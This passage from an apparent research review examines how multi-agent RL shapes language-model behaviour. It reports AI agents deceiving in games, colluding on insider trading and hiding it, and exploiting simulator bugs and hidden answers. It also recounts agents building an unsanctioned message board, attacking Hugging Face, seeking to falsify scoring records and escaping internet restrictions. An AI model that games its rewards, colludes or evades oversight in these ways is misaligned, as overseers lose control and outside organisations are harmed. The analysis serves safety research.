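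This is a convincing moral argument about the game itself. A lie normally wrongs people because they had reason to expect the truth, but Werewolf players have agreed not to expect it. When every player is a copy of the same model, there is no person to mislead.

The prediction that a model will deceive only within the game needs evidence. The program that runs the game gives the same reward for a win whether or not the losers had agreed to be fooled. The model can learn to limit its lying to games only if something in its prompts identifies the situation as a game and training ties lying to that cue. People usually learn this limit because they also live outside the game, where lying has other consequences. A model that trains only on games doesn't encounter those consequences during that training.

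The original study of insecure code offers some support for Ye and colleagues. In one version, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The code was still insecure, but writing it was now a reasonable way to help, and the researchers found no emergent misalignment. Training on the same output can therefore have different effects depending on the reason given for it. But when Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after this training, they found significant misalignment if the questions included cues from the training prompts, so the educational purpose had limited when misalignment appeared but had not eliminated it.

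Permission to deceive is also less clear in some of the games that developers find most useful. In a price negotiation, many people accept a seller hiding the lowest price they would take, but not inventing a rival offer. The prompts for a simulated negotiation and a real one could be almost identical, leaving the model with no sign that the game's looser rules no longer apply. A model would be much less likely to mistake Werewolf for a real task, because the game has night kills and secret roles.

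Ye and colleagues report no tests outside Werewolf. One way to test the defence would be to train two copies of a model on the same deceptive statements, presented to one copy as moves in a game whose players all expect bluffing and to the other as reports to a client who expects the truth. If the defence is right, the first copy should be more honest than the second after training, both in ordinary conversation and in settings that resemble the game.

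### Telling the model that the behaviour is allowed

Developers can also deliberately tell the model that the behaviour is permitted. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leave it out when they use the model. For example, they trained a model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer, using prompts that asked for code that would work only on that test. When later given an ordinary prompt, the model cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than one trained on the same data without the instruction.

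The instruction may work because it leaves training less to change. Suppose a model cheats with probability p and otherwise solves the problem honestly. Training on an example of cheating pushes the model towards cheating in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.1 with an ordinary prompt and the instruction raises it to 0.9, the push is one-ninth as large. Any cheating the model does learn may also depend on the instruction, which is absent later.

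This fits another finding by Wichers and colleagues, that instructions generally protected better if they made the original model misbehave more (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). But the simple explanation is incomplete, because the instructions also protected Qwen-2-7B, which did not cheat under any of them before training.

The method worked in four settings: cheating on programming tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with a user's wrong mathematics, and writing abusive replies. Its effectiveness can depend on small differences in wording. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour helped much less, so a change of prompt alone does not explain the benefit.

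Dubiński and colleagues found that this kind of protection can fail when a later prompt resembles the training instruction. One of their datasets consisted of obvious lies, which makes it the closest of these experiments to a game of deception. The inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but became misaligned again when given the training instruction, some harmless prompts of a similar form, or even prompts with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. Both conditions are common in RL, so the method might work better there.

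Wichers and colleagues did not test inoculation prompting in games, and they left RL to future work. MacDiarmid and colleagues used it with RL and found that it reduced the spread of misbehaviour from reward hacking, but they did not use it in hidden-role games.

A hidden-role game arguably contains such an instruction already, because its rules give the werewolf a reason to hide. If inoculation works the same way here, those rules might limit how far the lying spreads. But the findings on triggers suggest that later telling the model "This is not a game, so be honest" might make it less honest, because the sentence mentions the game.

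A direct experiment would train copies of one model on the same games with three kinds of prompt: the rules alone, the rules with a statement that all players accept lying, and the rules with a request to be honest. Researchers would then repeat the AI-LieDar dialogues with no mention of games, with game-like details, and with a statement that the conversation is not a game.

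## Do competition and cooperation in training shape how agents treat others?

Hidden-role games reward deception directly. Most other games reward players for collecting things such as money or food, and the players work out how to treat one another. If players who grab or cheat collect more, training will reinforce grabbing and cheating, even though the designers didn't set out to reward either.

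### The argument that contests favour ambition

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagines developers training many agents for a long time in a rich virtual world, with a simple reward such as gathering virtual food. To gather more than their rivals, the agents might work out the world's physics, invent new ways to communicate or form coalitions. The developers want these general skills and care little about the food. But competition would also reinforce goals that help in almost every situation, which Ngo expects to include amassing resources and building coalitions.

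Suppose developers give such an agent a little extra training for a real job, such as running a company, in which it should not hoard resources for itself. The agent could lose its old aim, or it could keep the aim and learn that feigning obedience is the best way to gain power later. It would look like a good chief executive in either case. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one additional inference, while the first requires removing an aim that long training had repeatedly reinforced.

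Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) say in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that selection continues after training, when people choose which agents to use. If companies keep the bargaining agents that win most often, ruthless agents could spread even if no developer trained them to be ruthless.

Ngo's conclusion depends on four premises. The agent must get most of its general ability from the contests, and nearly all of the contests must reward grabbing resources, which they may not do if other players punish greed. The agent must also learn an aim that it carries into other settings, rather than a tactic for one game. Finally, later training must be too weak to undo that aim.

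Today's language models do not fit the first premise well. They learn most of what they know from human writing before they play any games, and self-play like SPIRAL's is very short by comparison. By Ngo's own reasoning, the long first phase of training should have more influence, and for a language model that phase is text prediction. Human writing contains plenty of fraud and revenge, and Hammond and colleagues warn that models can pick up bad dispositions from it. But a model that starts with human habits is very different from one trained from scratch on contests. The practical question is whether those habits survive when a game rewards something else.

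### A game in which selfishness pays

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard way to study whether competition and cooperation in training shape how agents treat others. In it, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | Learner 3, partner 3 | Learner 0, partner 5 |
| Learner defects | Learner 5, partner 0 | Learner 1, partner 1 |

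If the partner cooperates with probability p, defecting earns the learner 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p on average, and cooperating earns 3p. Defecting always earns more, by 1 + p, so RL on the learner's own payoff makes defection more common. Two such learners end up with 1 each, when they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

If each player's reward is instead the sum of both payoffs, cooperating earns 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p, and defecting earns 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Cooperation is now better by 3 − 2p, which is always at least 1, so the same learning algorithm in the same game learns to cooperate rather than defect.

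Repeating the game gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate if its partner retaliates against defection. A partner that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. Over ten rounds against this partner, constant cooperation earns 30 points and constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Early in self-play, however, the other copy has not yet learned to retaliate, so defecting brings a higher reward right away. Once both copies have learned to defect, a copy that cooperates alone gets 0 points for that round instead of 1.

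### What selfish training does to language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would fall into this trap despite their human-derived habits. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play, rewarding each player only for its own payoff. The first of their three games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompts called the moves A and B and never named the game, to keep models from simply recalling what they had read about it.

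In the second game, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends one message and then says how many coins they want. If the requests add up to more coins than there are, the program divides the coins in proportion to the requests. Before the next round, both players see each other's hand and request, so each can tell whether the other lied.

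Every model ended up greedy in all three games. In the item game, the models learned to ask for as much as possible of everything, including items they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. They did not learn to lie because they could be greedy in that game without lying.

Piche and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that training removed the models' cooperative habits. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the greedy payoff of 1 and lost that advantage during training. But two players choosing at random would average 2.25 with the payoffs in the table above, so the early scores don't prove that the models began with a habit of cooperating. In the other two games, Llama and Gemma played badly at first and then moved directly to greedy play. The results show more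 clearly that whatever cooperative habits the models had were too weak to keep them from becoming greedy.

A Qwen model with seven billion parameters did learn to deceive when it was trained against a fixed partner, GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, it began to take advantage of the larger model. For example, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which would mean that it valued the coins more and should get them. GPT-OSS-120B, on its low reasoning setting, accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. The reward was the same as in self-play, so the difference seems to be that the fixed partner could be fooled into giving up coins.

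These experiments support the premise that competition can reward greed and manipulation. They do not test Ngo's premise that such behaviour becomes a lasting aim, because the researchers observed the models only in these games. A model that asks for every coin in Trust-and-Split may still share credit fairly in an office task.

### When both sides need a deal

An earlier project found that selfish self-play made messages more accurate. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had GPT-3.5 negotiate over books, hats and balls. If the two final proposals did not fit together, both players got nothing. A player's reward was

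r = X + λY

where X is the value of its own items and Y is the value of its partner's. The researchers used λ = 0 for selfish players, λ = 1 for cooperative ones and λ = −1 for a strictly competitive game. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself and then learned to imitate the dialogues that had earned more than the average reward.

| Reward | Partner | Score before | Score after |
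|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Selfish | People | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | Itself | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative | People | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The share of messages that misstated the player's values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted an earlier agreement fell from 27% to 6% under the selfish reward and from 24% to 4% under the cooperative one. This measure counts both lies and confusion, so much of the fall may come from the model learning to keep track of the game. Most of the increase in scores also came from reaching agreement more often. In games with people that ended in a deal, scores under the selfish reward did not rise with training.

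Under the strictly competitive reward, the model learned to submit the items that its opponent should receive instead of its own. Two copies that both did this could still make a deal, but in preliminary tests about 95% of games with people ended without one. Liao and colleagues think this happened because few early games produced a deal to learn from. So strict competition does not automatically produce a skilled manipulator, at least from a weak starting model.

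The two projects used different models and training methods, but the games' rules alone could explain why agents were honest in one and greedy in the other. In the GPT-3.5 game, a player that demanded everything usually got nothing, while in Trust-and-Split it still got at least half the coins. Penalizing greed may therefore be as important as the choice between a selfish and a shared reward.

### Sharing the reward

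In Trust-and-Split, rewarding each player with the sum of both players' payoffs worked as long as both were trained that way. The best outcome is for the player who values the coins at 10 to take all of them, which averages 50 per player over many rounds. If both always ask for everything, they average 27.5. The table shows the average reward per round for three versions of the Qwen model, including the reciprocal version, which was trained with Advantage Alignment.

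| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared reward | Shared reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Shared reward | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal | Reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal | Shared reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocal | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The models trained on a shared reward performed almost perfectly with each other, but a selfish partner paired with one of them took nearly three times as much as it did. They had never needed to defend themselves, because their partner's gains in training also counted as their own reward. If a company released such an agent into a market, others would be likely to exploit it, and the company would soon have a reason to replace it with a tougher one.

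### Learning to reciprocate

Advantage Alignment makes the learner's treatment of its partner depend on how things have been going. It replaces the usual advantage with

A = A₁ + βγ · S · A₂

A₁ is the learner's advantage from the move, and A₂ is its partner's. S is the sum of the learner's advantages in earlier rounds, with the most recent weighted most heavily. γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term.

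Suppose a generous move lowers the learner's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and βγ is 0.5. If the earlier rounds have gone well and S is +2, then A = −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = +2, and the generous move becomes more likely. If the partner has been taking everything and S is −2, then A = −1 − 3 = −4, and the move becomes less likely. The learner therefore learns to help its partner when the game is going well for the learner, and to stop helping when it is not.

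In one game of Trust-and-Split, the reciprocal model responded to a greedy request with one of its own, then cooperated again when its partner did. A selfish model learned to cooperate when it was trained against a fixed reciprocal one, because it could not earn more by cheating.

The method is still unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greed. The average self-play score of 41.6 has a standard deviation of 8.5, about what we would expect if those two runs scored 27.5 and the other six around 46. The average therefore doesn't describe a typical run, which ends in either good cooperation or none. On a different model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs with the settings used for Qwen broke down and produced malformed text. The reciprocal model also took somewhat more than its share from unconditional cooperators. Training requires both players' rewards, which rival companies would be unlikely to share.

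The same experiments test another common proposal, training an agent with varied partners so that it doesn't just learn to get along with one. Piche and colleagues drew some opponents from a pool of the model's earlier versions. Removing only this pool from the full method lowered the average score in the item game from 111.4 to 82.7, the greedy level. With the pool but without the added term in the formula, all the runs became greedy in every game. Varied partners therefore seem to help mainly learners that already have a reason to cooperate. Earlier versions of one model are also a narrow range of partners, and would not prepare an agent for a person who misunderstands the rules or is slow to reply.

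### Rewards for moral rules

A designer can also reward a rule of conduct. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three kinds of reward. The selfish reward was the model's own payoff, and the utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward, named after the school of ethics that judges acts by rules, penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

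This rule can protect the learner better than a shared reward does. Suppose a designer subtracts a penalty c from the ordinary payoff whenever the model breaks the rule. Against a partner who has just cooperated, defecting earns 1 + 4p − c, so cooperation is better if c is greater than 1 + p. A penalty above 2 is always enough. Against a partner who has just defected, no penalty applies and defecting still earns more. The learner can therefore defend itself, which a utilitarian reward discourages. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that earlier studies found a similar trade-off, in which moral constraints can encourage cooperation but make models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

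Tennant and colleagues also showed that moral rewards could undo earlier selfish training. This result is relevant to Ngo's last premise, but the selfish phase was short and taught a strategy for one simple game. Ngo had in mind an aim reinforced over years of simulated life.

They then tested the models in four games not used in training, and some of the moral strategies carried over. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games were too similar to the training game to show that the models had learned a general principle. The objection is fair, because all of the games offer two players a choice between two moves for known payoffs. A model could carry over a habit of picking a certain kind of option without any wider concern for others. A more demanding test would give the model an ordinary task, such as sharing a limited computing budget with other programs, without listing the payoffs.

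### Teaching obedience in a simulated world

Ngo proposes putting human instructions into the simulated world and giving agents large rewards or penalties depending on whether they follow them. Many of the instructions should conflict with what the agents already want, such as an order to give away food. Otherwise, agents could earn the rewards without learning to obey. In another post, he suggests making one agent stronger but giving a weaker agent a better view of the world, so that the stronger one does well by following the weaker one's directions.

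A commenter on *Multi-agent safety* replied that agents might learn to follow instructions only as a means to survive or gain resources, the same difficulty Ngo had raised about the chief executive. Ngo answered that obedience training could start earlier, perhaps a fifth of the way through training instead of at the very end, and that the instructions could directly oppose the agents' existing motives, but he agreed that the concern remained. The arrangement with the weaker agent has a related problem, since the stronger agent has a reason to obey only while the weaker one can see more than it can.

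Another commenter pointed out that agents told to jump might throw themselves off cliffs if the program measured how long they stayed off the ground. If every agent obeyed a voice from the sky, one could also climb a tree and shout "bring food" to get the others to feed it. Ngo describes the ideas in his series, *Shaping safer goals*, as speculative brainstorming, and the posts contain no experiments.

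### Softmax and shared interests

Softmax, a company co-founded by Emmett Shear, is building simulations to study how cooperation develops. Its open-source project, Metta, places small neural networks in a grid world and lets them share some of each other's rewards to imitate family ties. The hypothesis is that agents with these ties will learn to care for each other, and that this could help align more capable systems.

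Partial sharing can have odd effects. Suppose that each player in the prisoner's dilemma earns its own payoff plus a share s of its partner's. Cooperation is then better than defection if

s > (1 + p) / (4 − p)

The right-hand side is 1/4 when the partner never cooperates and 2/3 when it always does. With a share of one half, the learner does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates less than two thirds of the time, and by defecting otherwise, so it would take advantage of the most cooperative partners. Cooperating is the better choice against every partner only when the share is above two thirds.

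The more serious objection is that sharing rewards gives agents a reason to help one another, but not to help people outside the simulation, who contribute nothing to those rewards. Families and nations can likewise be loyal to their own members and ruthless to everyone else. The project has publicly described an environment and a hypothesis, and its small networks have no language, so it offers no evidence yet about how a language model would treat people.

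### Cannell's sealed worlds

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), independent researcher Jacob Cannell proposed training brain-like agents from scratch in a sealed simulation, without any knowledge of computers or the outside world. Developers could then watch how the agents treat one another, including when some gain power over others, and keep the designs that proved most altruistic. The agents would have no reason to pretend to be altruistic because they would not know they were being tested. Cannell thinks an altruistic agent should learn what others value, or else try to give others more power to shape their own futures.

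The obvious problem with applying this plan to language models is that they have already learned about computers, simulations and AI safety tests, and isolating the simulation can't remove that knowledge. Developers could start with a model that was never trained on such text, but they would have to give up much of the human writing that makes language models capable and replace it with an enormous amount of simulated experience. Ngo's concern would also apply in full, because these agents would form their habits in the simulation.

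Even if a test succeeded, an agent that was kind to its simulated neighbours might treat people differently after learning that its world had been an experiment. Cannell's post proposes a design and reports no trained agents, so nobody knows how large this difference would be.

### Cooperation against people

All of these proposals try to make agents cooperate, but cooperation can harm others. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately, and the suspects cooperate by both keeping quiet. Agents collude when they cooperate at the expense of someone outside their group. For example, suppose two sellers each earn 3 by keeping prices high and 1 by competing. If high prices cost their customers 5 more than competition does, the sellers gain 4 in total, but sellers and customers together lose 1. A reward equal to the sellers' combined earnings would still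 teach them to fix prices, because it leaves out the customers' losses.

Agents can collude without being trained to. Some Claude agents tried to fix the price of ore in the RuneScape market, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled study, compared single agents with teams in a simulation of insider trading.

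The agents managed a firm's investments. Public advice was to hold, but they also received confidential news of a coming merger. They decided whether to trade, reported their reasons to a manager and then answered a direct question about what they knew. The main comparison was between a single agent doing all of this and three copies of the same model dividing the work. The first copy passed on information, the second recommended a strategy, and the third decided and wrote the report. The experiment used seven models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and varied the instructions and the pressure on the agents. Each arrangement was run 14,000 times, and another language model judged the results.

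| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the confidential news | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded, hid the reason and kept hiding it when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams kept up a deception much more often than single agents (second row), almost entirely because they were more likely to make the improper trade (first row). After an improper trade, single agents wrote a deceptive report 90.8% of the time and teams 91.4%. If teams had made the trade only as often as single agents, they would have kept up a deception in about 32% of runs. The gap in sustained deception was largest, at 71 percentage points, when the firm's survival was at stake and the instructions stressed ethics.

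The division of work might explain part of this. The first agent was assigned to pass on both public and private signals, so the deciding agent received the confidential news from another agent, along with a recommendation. No prompt told the agents to use the news, but treating it as ordinary input could have made its use seem acceptable. The researchers could have separated this effect from that of having several agents by asking a single agent to perform the same three roles in turn.

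Onyame and colleagues found that a team of models can behave worse than its members do alone. However, they tested finished models that had not been trained together and were not competing with one another, so the study is not evidence that competitive training makes models deceptive. El and Zou's experiments, in which models competed for an audience's approval, are more relevant to that question.

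Training on honesty reduced both improper trading and deception. The researchers trained each model on general examples of honesty, such as admitting an earlier lie, none of which involved insider trading. In teams, improper trades fell from 68% to 37% of runs, and sustained deception fell from 62% to 30%. In a second stage, called PACT, each model wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that a smaller, already honesty-trained model gave for every next token. Sustained deception then fell to 15% in teams and 6% in single agents.

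The second stage also gave the models more training, so its extra benefit may not be due to the method itself. For one model under a high risk of detection, the second stage made teams slightly worse, raising improper trades from 15% to 20%. But the first stage is good evidence that honesty can carry over from simple conversations to groups under pressure. The multi-agent proposals depend on this kind of transfer, and here it came from training on ordinary examples of honest answers, without a simulated society.

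## Can agents exploit the simulation or confuse it with the real world?

Training in a simulation reinforces any action that earns reward there, including actions that work only because of a bug. Suppose an agent earns 0.3 on average by playing a game as its designers intended, and a bug lets it earn 1. When the agent first exploits the bug, the action's advantage is +0.7, so the update makes that action more likely, just as it would for a legal move that earned the same reward.

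Agents can discover even rarely triggered bugs in a simulation by accident, because training runs are long. If ordinary play triggers a bug once in 100,000 episodes, an agent that plays 100 million episodes will trigger it about 1,000 times. A capable agent can also look for bugs deliberately.

### Hide and seek

The best-known example of agents exploiting a simulation predates language-model agents. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained small neural networks to play hide and seek in a simulated physical world. Up to three hiders faced up to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could drag objects and lock them so that the other team could not move them. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned +1 at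 every step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team received a reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents learned by self-play, and each side's new strategy forced the other to respond.

| Episodes of training | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
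| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to get over the shelter's walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area first |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the sequence. But seekers could stand on a box, grip it and carry it along, which the researchers called box surfing, because the program let agents move themselves even when they were not on the ground. Packt Hub lists other faults that the agents found. Hiders used errors in the simulated contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders ran away with a box forever unless the researchers penalised agents for leaving the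 area.

Competition drove this search. Box surfing would have gained the seekers little while they could still use ramps. Once the hiders had locked the ramps away, a seeker that happened to ride a box over the wall could change its reward from −1 to +1, which was a large advantage. Baker and colleagues also trained agents without competition, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved the boxes much less when novelty in any detail of the scene counted, because most of the new situations they could reach did not involve the boxes.

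Competition also partly fixed the problem, because the hiders learned to lock the boxes. But hiders working alone or in pairs often didn't have time to lock them all. Opponents will close a loophole only if it lowers their reward and they can respond to it. If all the agents benefit from the same loophole, none of them has a reason to close it.

### Simulators made of code, tools and other models

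A simulator for language-model agents usually has no physics, only code that marks answers, tools such as a browser or file storage, and often other models that judge the work or play other people. An agent can find a stored answer instead of solving the task, use a tool in an unplanned way, or persuade a judge model to give a high score. When a proposer writes the tasks, the tasks themselves may have faults.

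OpenAI described such behaviour in its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its researchers reviewed the written reasoning from the RL runs that had produced the model mainly responsible for the attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it, and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site had no option to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time there.

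Agents cheated more often as these training runs progressed. They mostly found answers on public websites or in earlier versions of the code. In a run that OpenAI examined separately, agents also increasingly probed the surrounding computer systems, and some received rewards for it.

This is what we would expect if the rewards were teaching the model to cheat. But the model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable model would find more loopholes even if it were no more inclined to look for them. To test which explanation is right, OpenAI could repeat part of the training with the known loopholes closed and compare how often the original and retrained models cheat on new tasks. OpenAI also points out that developers sometimes want a model to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

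### Two mistakes about what is real

An agent may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, in which case the test makes it look safer than it is. It may also do real harm because it mistakes a real system for part of an exercise.

Experimental evidence suggests that recognising a test changes how models behave. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. The study did not examine whether training among other agents makes models better at recognising tests.

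A model can also look worse in a test than in ordinary use because the conditions differ. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task during a cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt, or standing instructions, used in ChatGPT. OpenAI cites this as evidence that its products are better protected than its research models. The result also means that the model's behavior depends heavily on its instructions, so people who run it with different ones may not get the same protection.

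Anthropic has reported cases of the opposite mistake, in which models took real systems for part of an exercise. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

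Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model were taking part in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, adds that the models differed in how they responded to evidence that the targets were real. This matters for safety because better labelling of exercises might help a model that stops when it sees such evidence but would do little for one that carries on.

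These incidents happened during evaluations, but training could encourage the same mistake. If every computer that an agent attacks in training is a practice target, the agent never loses reward for failing to check whether a target is real. Developers could test this explanation by training two copies of a model on the same exercises, except that some of one copy's exercises would also include systems with clear signs of belonging to a real outsider. Attacking those systems would lower that copy's reward. If the explanation is right, that copy should be more careful than the other in a new exercise.

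### What the agents knew in the July attack

The Hugging Face attack also happened during an evaluation, but mistaking reality for a simulation does not explain it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

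Wijk and colleagues, of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, read the agents' reasoning and found that the agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task. They found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of it. This contradicts a suggestion by Fortune (2026), soon after the attack, that the models might not have considered their conduct cheating. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A handful considered alerting a person, but none did.

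The finding about intent comes from only 10 to 30 transcripts. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, read most of the material, and found that it often adopted the agents' point of view. That bias would more likely make the agents look innocent than guilty, so it does not weaken the conclusion that many knew they were exceeding their task.

The agents did misjudge how OpenAI would score them. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they thought a program would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. They cheated anyway, and many looked for ways to falsify the record. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so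 the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the answers.

Impossible tasks contributed to the attack. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If that estimate is right, models had already passed some tasks by unintended routes, since only 22% were unsolved, and the test overstated the skill it was supposed to measure.

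### Did training agents to work together contribute?

The message board began during training. On 12 May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on a shared software service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI trained the internal research model while this first board existed. In early July, OpenAI took the service offline and replaced it, which erased the messages, but agents in the ExploitGym evaluation built a new board within days.

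OpenAI links this behaviour to multi-agent training. It trains its most capable models to divide work among agents, which exchange information through an official collaboration tool. It believes the models generalised from this and began using improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

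This explanation also fits the fact that some agents risked ruining their own attempts by running experiments to gather information for the others. An agent concerned only with its own score would have little reason to do this. But many of these agents thought their attempts had already failed, so they had little to lose.

The evidence is incomplete. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the collaboration tool, and a language model could have learned from human writing that asking strangers for help on a message board is worthwhile. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular RL runs. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with and without the collaboration tool, then place both where earlier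 agents had left notes.

If OpenAI is right, cooperation encouraged the exploitation, whereas competition encouraged it in hide and seek. Cooperation also removed a safeguard. The hiders had a reason to prevent box surfing because it reduced their reward, but the agents on the message board expected to benefit from one another's discoveries. Making agents more cooperative could therefore make faults in a simulator more dangerous, because one agent's discovery can quickly reach hundreds of others.

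### What developers changed

OpenAI says it has isolated its research systems more strictly and begun monitoring the reasoning of its most capable models during RL as well as in evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also using reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour more widely during training, setting thresholds for intervening in a run, and training agents to resist messages from unverified sources. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that the company paused RL for two weeks on models it was preparing for release.

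OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But if developers also penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, a model that cheats silently will earn more reward than one that admits it, and the monitoring will become less useful.

Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, calls this a temporary halt in AI training, which makes it sound broader than it was.

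These changes did not prevent another incident at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026), a single agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. Because this happened during training, a successful evasion could have earned reward and become more likely, so it is important to detect such behaviour before the next update.

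OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any other use of them with tools. The Associated Press (September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

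## Can adversarial training make a model safer?

Competition can also make a model safer if the players compete over whether it misbehaves. Developers already employ people to look for requests that draw harmful answers out of a model, a practice called red teaming, and then train the model to handle those requests. In adversarial training, another model, the attacker, looks for them instead. In the self-play version, the attacker and the defender learn at the same time.

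### One model on both sides

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have a single model attack and defend. Their system, Self-RedTeam, starts from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. A round has five steps:

1. The program picks a request. Half the time, the model rewrites it as the attacker. A harmful request must keep its aim but look less suspicious, and a harmless one must look suspicious but stay harmless.
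2. The same model answers as the defender. Each role reasons in private first, so the defender sees only the finished request.
3. A judge model called WildGuard decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
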